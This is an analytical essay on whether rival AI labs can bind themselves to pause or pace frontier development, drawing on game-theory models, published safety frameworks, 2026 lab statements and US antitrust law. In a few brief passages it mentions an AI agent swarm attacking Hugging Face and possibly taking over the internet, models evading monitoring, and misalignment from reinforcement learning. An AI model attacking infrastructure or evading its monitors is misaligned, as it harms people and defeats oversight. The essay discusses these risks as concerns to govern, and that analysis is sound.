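A contract might force one lab to stop, but its competitors could carry on. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. But rivals might slow down too if the promise reassures them, alarms them or sets an example they feel pressure to follow. Their reaction depends a good deal on what a lab gains by racing while another pauses.

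### Two small games

Suppose two labs each choose between pausing and racing without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters.

| What the labs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races and the other pauses | Racer 4, pauser 0 | Racer 2, pauser 0 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. If one lab announces that it will pause, the other still does better by racing, and if it believes the announcement, it expects to get 4 from racing instead of 1. A lab that bound itself to pause whatever happened would get 0, because its rival would race.

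A binding promise that depends on the rival's behaviour works much better. Suppose one lab must pause if it can verify that its rival has paused, and will race otherwise. The rival can no longer get 4. It gets 3 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it pauses. But the rival could fake a pause if the lab couldn't verify it. And if the promise weren't binding, the lab would be tempted to race for 4 once its rival had paused.

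In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, a lab does best by doing the same as its rival. If a lab gets 3 when both pause, 0 when it pauses alone, 2 when it races alone and 1 when both race, its best choice depends on p, the probability that its rival will pause. Pausing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so pausing is better when p is above one half. An announcement that raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the announcing lab will pause from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore enough to make the rival pause, even if nobody can enforce the promise.

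Even in the stag hunt, a rival has some reason to doubt a lab's promise to pause. A lab that intends to race also wants its rival to pause, because its payoff is then 2 instead of 1. Since honest and dishonest labs have the same reason to make the promise, it is more convincing if outsiders can see the lab preparing to pause.

### Which game are the labs playing?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published in July 2026, made the usual argument that everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That is true of both games, since a lone pauser gets 0 in each. The games differ in whether a lab would still race if it were sure its rivals had paused.

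At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign that the labs face a coordination problem. If both men meant it, their labs are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But their answers didn't commit them to anything, and their investors may see the payoffs differently. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

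The danger of the technology may itself decide which game the labs are in. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of the risk of racing:

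- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting joint slowdown is stable.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and an all-out race is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. An announcement could matter most between these values, where each firm would keep pace if it expected the other to. Below 0.5, racing is so profitable that firms would race despite any announcement. Above 1, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

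In the model, both firms know the risk and agree on it, which isn't true of AI labs. Labs can also hide their progress, because they use their strongest models internally before releasing them. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms see each other's progress only after a delay, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

*Racing to Ruin* adds a timing problem. When firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, each would rather stop second, once it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Two labs that both say "we will pause if you do" may therefore keep racing while each waits for the other to stop. Faster detection can make this worse at first, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof.

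### Models of carelessness and commitment

Labs can also race by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

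If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. The formulas give these results for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | What teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Nothing | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | Everything | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% |

An announcement that reduces enmity would make this race safer, but one that reveals how close the teams are in capability could make it more dangerous. The second result is less certain, because *Information in risky technology races* finds that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help in the early, uncertain stages, and cautions against relying too much on any single model.

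Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include promises or pauses. Its teams choose their safety level once, and the race has a single winner. Real labs release a new AI model every few months, watch one another and can change course, so a promise to stop could affect several rounds of decisions.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers can agree beforehand to work safely. They then work toward a large prize over about 100 rounds. Working safely costs money, while working unsafely is 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out the careless developer's gains. At that speed, if the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, developers tend to work unsafely even though they would jointly do better by working safely. If a developer signs the agreement and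 then cheats, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that copied successful strategies. When punishment was left to a developer's partner, the most successful strategy at intermediate risks was to sign a safety agreement, work safely with anyone who also signed, punish signers who cheated, and work unsafely with anyone who refused to sign. Developers who worked safely without any agreement did best only when the risk was high. When punishment was inefficient, some developers signed and then cheated. These results support a pause agreement with penalties much more than a one-sided announcement.

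Two of the model's assumptions fit AI labs badly. *To regulate or not* (2019), which set out the underlying race, assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. An AI catastrophe could also destroy a lab that had paused, so pausing would protect it less than the model implies. The model also assumes that labs can slow down a competitor that cheats, which they have no lawful way to do. An institution such as a regulator might be able to, but the penalty would then come from the law rather than from rivals.

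A more abstract result, from Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), helps with the wording of a promise. *A commitment folk theorem* describes a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom can hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. Hiring one is never worse than the alternatives, so both spouses can hire one and reach a cooperative settlement. The paper proves that in any two-player game, a rich enough set of commitment devices like these lawyers can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the labs' prisoner's dilemma, each lab can secure only 1 alone, so such devices could sustain a joint pause worth 3 to each.

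But the promise must have the right condition. If two labs each promise to match what the other does, they can keep their promises either by both pausing or by both racing. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each player's commitment device respond to the other player's device instead of the other player's action. A lab might promise, "We will pause at this threshold if you have adopted the same binding rule."

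This assumes that the devices work automatically and that each player can tell which device the other has chosen. Kalai and colleagues concede that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. Labs can read each other's published frameworks, but a lab's managers can rewrite its framework or reinterpret the trigger. A contract with an independent enforcer would be closer to the lawyer in the example.

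### How a rival might take the news

Announcing an exit condition can affect a rival in four ways. The rival may be reassured that it will not lose by slowing down. It may take the announcement as a warning that the technology is dangerous. It may see an opportunity to take the customers and researchers of the lab that stops. Or the announcement may help establish a norm, so that a lab without a similar rule looks irresponsible.

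In a stag hunt, announcing an exit condition can reassure a rival enough to cooperate, if the rival believes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same announcement gives the rival a chance to take advantage, and a more precise condition makes it easier to prepare. No frontier lab seems to have stopped for long enough to show which reaction is more likely. According to Axios, Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training, but a halt after a security failure is little evidence of how rivals would respond to a long one.

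A warning may be more powerful because it can change rivals' payoffs. If a rival becomes convinced that racing could destroy it too, the payoff from racing alone might fall from 4 to 2, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a lab gives up almost nothing by promising early to stop, so the promise is weak evidence of danger. The lab makes the real sacrifice when it stops, and what rivals learn from that depends on why they think it stopped.

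Publishing an exit condition in advance can make a later pause more informative, because rivals will know which finding was supposed to cause it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a new training method is dangerous. It expects the other lab to pause in 60% of cases where the method is dangerous and 5% of cases where it is harmless. If the lab pauses, the rival should raise its estimate to about 57%. But if commercial or technical reasons bring the share of harmless cases in which the lab pauses to 30%, the estimate should rise only to about 18%.

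In a fictional news report written for April Fools' Day 2026, Anthropic halts training and says little more than that its safety techniques are inadequate. Technology shares fall sharply and five countries quickly issue a joint statement. Readers objected that an unexplained halt would not produce such a favourable reaction. One proposed a more believable version, in which Anthropic tries less drastic fixes for weeks, learns that other labs have seen similar behaviour, has outside experts check its evidence and then presents it to its rivals.

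The story challenges the assumption that a lone pause would achieve nothing, but it can't show what rivals would do, because its writer chose their reactions. The readers' objection points to what is missing, which is evidence that rivals can examine. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's assessment suggest how difficult it might be to provide, since the evidence that would best persuade a rival might also help it go faster.

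### Promising to help the leader

OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-minded project that was close to AGI could have had a stronger effect than a promise to pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, merging teams usually makes the race safer. With μ and e both 1 and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if one of three teams joins another. The promise might also reduce enmity, since a lab that expects to share in a rival's success has less to fear from losing.

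A promise to help the winner could also make winning more attractive. Suppose coming first is worth 10 to a lab and coming second is worth 2, a difference of 8. If the loser's help raises the winner's payoff to 13 and the loser's to only 4, the difference grows to 9, and both labs have more reason to race. If the loser's payoff rises to 7 instead, the difference shrinks to 6. The effect therefore depends on the terms of the assistance, which OpenAI left to later agreements.

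OpenAI's requirement that the leader be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" could have encouraged rivals to take more care if they had known how to qualify. The labs would have needed to reveal their progress to decide who was leading, and in some versions of the model, revealing progress makes a close race more dangerous. There is no evidence that any lab became more careful to qualify for OpenAI's help.

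### What rivals copied after 2023

Safety frameworks are the best evidence that one lab's promise can create a norm. Anthropic's was the first, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting deployment, and eight, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, included conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI included conditions only for halting deployment.

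Pause rules spread, but less widely than procedures. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployment, some form of oversight and a process for updating the policy. Anthropic's example was only one of the causes. METR had promoted the idea, and the Seoul commitments and later laws also called for frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had still not published the framework they had promised.

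OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains direct evidence that the company copied procedures from rivals. In one footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy. In another, it credits Meta's framework with influencing its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

OpenAI's framework also has a pause rule. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule could let OpenAI resume once it had written the specification, although elsewhere the framework requires sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends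 removing that power and making the thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders.

The labs have set different triggers, which limits how far their rules can reassure each other. One of OpenAI's Critical thresholds is AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's revised threshold is a doubling of the normal rate of progress. OpenAI could therefore keep developing long after Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Meta promised to "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk, but METR's comparison shows that Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a dangerous acceleration of AI research would not have triggered the promise.

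When a lab copies a rival's rule, the copy may outlast the original. In 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. So OpenAI seems to have kept a rule for halting development after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. This is only modest evidence for the influence of norms, because OpenAI gives up very little by keeping an untested rule.

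### OpenAI's adjustment provision

OpenAI's April 2025 update also makes its restraint depend on competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this provision.

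In principle, a condition like this can support cooperation. The conditional promise in the prisoner's dilemma worked because it included a threat to race if the rival raced. But a careless rival has little to fear from OpenAI's provision. OpenAI does not offer to strengthen its safeguards if others strengthen theirs, and because the provision uses the word "may", rivals can't be sure OpenAI would respond at all. A careless rival might even welcome lower standards at OpenAI, because its own would then look less unusual.

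The provision also means the least careful company could weaken other companies' safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and three labs each score 80. A fourth lab, which scores 30, releases a dangerous system. If the other three had provisions like OpenAI's, each could consider lowering its score toward 31 and still be more protective than the fourth. The condition about overall risk should prevent most of that drop, but each lab could argue that its own system adds little danger when a worse one is already available.

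OpenAI's public acknowledgement is the most useful part of the provision. It would let outsiders check whether the rival's system was really as dangerous as OpenAI said, and it would make it harder for OpenAI to back away quietly. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the other conditions.

Anthropic had broadened a similar exception in October 2024, six months before OpenAI's update. OpenAI had evidently studied Anthropic's revised policy, because it cited the policy when adopting the new reports. This does not prove that OpenAI copied the exception, but the sequence gives some reason to doubt that only good practices spread. If a rival adopts both a pause rule and an exception for careless competitors, its promise to pause may lapse when competition is most dangerous.

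### Does hiring spread good practices?

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

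The mechanism is plausible, because a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to a lab and competitors want to hire the same people. But Amodei gives no examples, and the evidence is his own impression of how other companies reacted. Companies can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's access for embedded evaluators looks like the kind of response Amodei describes, but OpenAI then gave its assessors less access.

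Competition for researchers should work best at getting rivals to copy practices that attract researchers without making their work harder, such as publishing safety research or letting staff raise concerns. A long pause might attract people who are worried about AI, but it would also take away the large training runs that draw many researchers to a frontier lab. If some left for competitors, those competitors would learn that continuing to race helps them recruit.

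Amodei also says the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, though he thinks others can still have some influence. This makes it a weak way to spread a pause, because a lab that stops alone gradually loses the lead that makes others want to copy it. A short pause with published evidence might preserve enough of that lead to pressure rivals. During a long pause, Anthropic would increasingly have to rely on governments, or on an agreement its rivals had already signed.

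## Can rival labs bind themselves to slow down together?

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that if a system existed for checking what other labs were doing, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a market leader was declaring itself ready to halt work on its most lucrative products.

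A promise to pause if rival labs also pause addresses Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, which is that careless developers would take the lead. It can work only if the labs agree on what triggers the pause, can verify that each lab has stopped, and have a way to respond to any lab that cheats.

### What a joint promise needs

Anthropic recognised part of this in June, when it wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The labs' policies have no shared trigger, because OpenAI and Anthropic have set very different thresholds for AI that speeds up research.

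Verification is difficult because a lab that stops training new models still needs its chips to serve customers, so a busy data centre doesn't show whether training has stopped. Embedded evaluators could check what the chips are doing, since METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. They could tell the other labs only whether each lab had complied, and keep the technical details confidential. Their reports could also provide some of the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on.

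The simplest response to cheating is for everyone else to resume racing. Whether that threat deters a lab depends on how quickly the others would find out. If the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section are monthly, a lab gets 3 when both pause, 4 when it races alone and 1 when both race. If two labs agree to pause for six months and both keep their word, each gets 18. A lab that cheats from the start gets 4 a month until its rival notices and resumes, then 1 a month after that.

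| Months before the rival notices | Cheat's total | Gain or loss against 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −9 |
| 3 | 15 | −3 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | +3 |

A lab gains by cheating from the start only if the cheating stays hidden for more than four months. But in the final month, a lab can cheat without losing any later cooperation. A rival that expects this has a reason to cheat a month earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each month before that, so the whole agreement can collapse. Ending a pause when the labs meet a safety condition is therefore safer than ending it on a date everyone knows in advance.

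Another problem with the threat to resume is that a lab that had stopped because it thought a model was dangerous would have to develop that model to punish a rival for cheating. A fine or a forfeited bond would punish only the rival.

### Coordinated pausing

The most developed scheme dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
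2. Each time a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models it has already released, and publishes no related research.
3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
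5. Developers resume the paused work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme is narrower than a general moratorium because a particular test result triggers each pause, which covers only related work. But Alaga and Schuett do not specify how badly a model must do to fail. They want the threshold for failure to be high because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. They also do not define "similar" models, though they suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or computing power. A lab that wanted to continue could therefore deny that its model resembled the one that failed.

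It would have a strong motive to do so, because step 3 asks a company to give up income over a test that a competitor's model failed. Labs might then prefer that nobody test too hard. A trailing lab might instead welcome a failure that also halted the leader. Both problems are reasons to let an independent body run the tests.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is a weaker consensus than it seems, because each expert could have had a different threshold in mind for "sufficiently".

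The scheme comes in four versions:

| Version | Who starts the pause | What makes other labs join |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab, for itself | Public pressure |
| Collective agreement | A lab whose model fails under the agreed conditions | The agreement between the labs |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests several labs' models | Each lab's promise to pause if any of the models fails |
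| Legal requirement | A lab whose model fails tests required by law | The law, probably with fines |

A voluntary scheme would be the quickest to start, but it would leave each lab to judge itself. The mutual auditor is the most attractive version that labs could set up without new legislation. The same independent auditor would decide on pauses and verify them, and its contracts could include a penalty for ignoring a failed test.

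### From support to duties in 2026

Public support for slowing down has failed to produce a pause before. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, as Felstead recounts. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI lab the same year.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's June offer by saying that governments should decide. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* developed this position, calling for national and international standards with common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Giving governments the final word is reasonable, but OpenAI's response left Anthropic without a partner.

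In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting development. The letter could not bind the signatories' employers. It may still matter if a lab breaks a joint promise, because employees can put a lot of pressure on a lab by threatening to leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

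Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

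- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law is an obstacle.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so he was asking for less than Anthropic had offered in June.

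The endorsements came within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising evaluators the same access. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also endorsed the idea, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Altman's promise about evaluators was the only one in these statements, and OpenAI has only partly kept it.

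President Donald Trump rejected the idea. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that he called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and suggested that pacing would hand China an advantage. Two weeks later he hosted the companies at the White House, where they signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of protection:

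- Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These procedures are useful, and an agreed role for outside auditors is a small step toward verification. But the accord doesn't specify any finding that would require a company to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding.

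On 30 November Altman and Brockman came closer to stating an exit condition. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing they have enough safeguards. Constantin notes that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied or what would happen to a lab that did not.

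| Statement | What the companies took on | Trigger for slowing down | Decider | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer, June | Nothing yet, since it only "expects" that it would join a pause | Rivals verifiably slow down | Left open | None |
| Amodei's plan, 12 September | Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | Limits for companies and governments to agree | Left open | Bad publicity, if evaluators report a lapse |
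| White House accord, 29 September | Four layers of controls and regular meetings | None | None for a slowdown | None |
| OpenAI's proposals, 30 November | A stated willingness to forgo superintelligence | A shared limit, with no figure | Left open | None |

The labs began these six months disagreeing about who should decide and ended them publicly supporting some kind of common limit. That was real progress in their public statements, but none of them bound itself to slow down if the others did.

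### The search for a shared number

OpenAI's November proposal depended on a measure that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward earlier that month. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. A model's pretraining loss is its average error in these predictions, which falls as the model improves. Perplexity expresses the same quantity in another way.

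Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a proposal by Pachocki. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7. He wanted developers to commit to stopping at a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone", such as finding a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. His proposal is much closer to a usable trigger than anything in the accord because it pairs a number with a condition for resuming.

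However, the number is hard to compare across labs. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models have a total error of 910 on the same passage. One divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.70 per token, while the other uses 1,400 and scores 0.65. A limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. The labs could fix this by dividing the error by the number of characters instead and having a neutral party choose the test passages.

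Anthropic's chief science officer raised deeper objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. According to his figures, reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

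Kaplan also warned that a lab could avoid the limit by adjusting its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And if labs restricted only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He suggested also tracking models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they accelerate AI research.

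These are strong objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki had not quite proposed that. He wrote of "perplexity and other measurements". Several measures would be harder to cheat than one but would also give labs more to argue about. An agreement could avoid some of those arguments by treating the limit as reached when any one measure passes its threshold. The exchange is also encouraging because two rivals published figures that labs rarely share and argued about a trigger in terms outsiders can check.

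### When a joint pause breaks the law

A joint pause might be illegal even with a perfect trigger. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

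A safety motive might not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Labs could reply that the people a dangerous model might harm are mostly not its customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. Labs could also cite the court's 1984 ruling on televised college football, which applied the rule of reason to a limit on output because the sport cannot exist without some agreement between teams, though the court still struck the limit down.

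The antitrust risk depends heavily on how the pause is designed. The risk is low when each lab decides for itself under public pressure, because the labs have made no agreement. A formal agreement to pause carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still reduce another's output, so a court might treat the contracts as an agreement between the labs. If a statute required the pause, most of the risk would disappear, because the labs would be complying with the law rather than conspiring.

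The firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a joint pause credible are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement. A company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, whom federal officials cannot restrain.

Labs could reduce the antitrust risk by pausing only the dangerous work and resuming it once they meet the safety condition. They could let the auditor hold their technical information, and keep prices, customers and release dates out of the discussion. They could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Customers and states could still sue.

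### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December.

The subscribers have a difficult case if they rely mainly on those public statements. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone is not enough to take a conspiracy claim past its early stages. Altman was expressing an opinion when he wrote that he agreed with Amodei. The only specific step he promised to copy was admitting evaluators, which does not reduce output. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown had harmed them. A binding pause would give future plaintiffs much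 better evidence.

The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, and that Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Altman is right about the work a lab can do alone, such as admitting evaluators, publishing its test results or delaying its own model. But a lab that signed a contract with its rivals to stop training would risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei is right to seek legal protection for joint work.

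*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argues for structuring the safety talks without one. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but would welcome guidance from regulators on safety cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. An article in Lawfare recommends that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

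Guidance would probably be enough for the kinds of cooperation that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists as useful, such as joint testing and sharing information. It seems too weak to support a binding pause, because it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. The White House's approval of the accord doesn't exempt the companies either. The safest route to an enforceable pause is a statute that requires one, which Felstead considers the cleanest solution but the least likely soon. In the second essay, Amodei moved in that direction, proposing that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with testing, audits and embedded evaluators.

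### Would pacing protect the leaders?

The antitrust concern has substance, since companies that agree to slow down could spend less on research while customers wait longer for better products. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that he was not worried enough to delay its share offering. Amodei's own essay gives some support to the suspicion that his proposal serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

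How much a slowdown helps the leader depends on its form. Suppose the leading lab's models score 100 on some measure of capability, a smaller rival's score 80, and both labs gain 20 points a year. A speed limit of 10 points a year would keep the leader 20 points ahead indefinitely. A ceiling of 110 would stop the leader after six months and let the rival catch up a year later. The objection is therefore much stronger against a speed limit than against a ceiling like the one Pachocki proposed. Labs could address more of the objection by letting any developer join on the same terms, exempting models far below the frontier and letting a public body choose the limit.

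### The absence of China

An agreement between American labs would not bind Chinese ones. The investor David Sacks argued that a US regulator for AI would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). The same argument applies to a voluntary slowdown.

Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports tighter export controls on advanced chips. He also welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could spread a warning, but it does not limit what either country builds.

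Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees with Sacks that China matters but draws the opposite conclusion. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. They favor pausing research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would favor resuming research, but as slowly as possible without losing.

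Which side is right depends mainly on how long the slowdown would last. If American labs lead by several months, they could delay by a few weeks to repair a safeguard or finish a test and still be ahead, so an agreement between them would be enough. A delay of several years would outlast any plausible lead, so China would have to take part. Governments would then have to verify the slowdown, perhaps by limiting the scale of training and tracking the chips it requires. American labs could help by testing a verification system on each other first, because Chinese negotiators would have little reason to trust one that its inventors had never accepted themselves.

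## Do commitments survive investors and competition?

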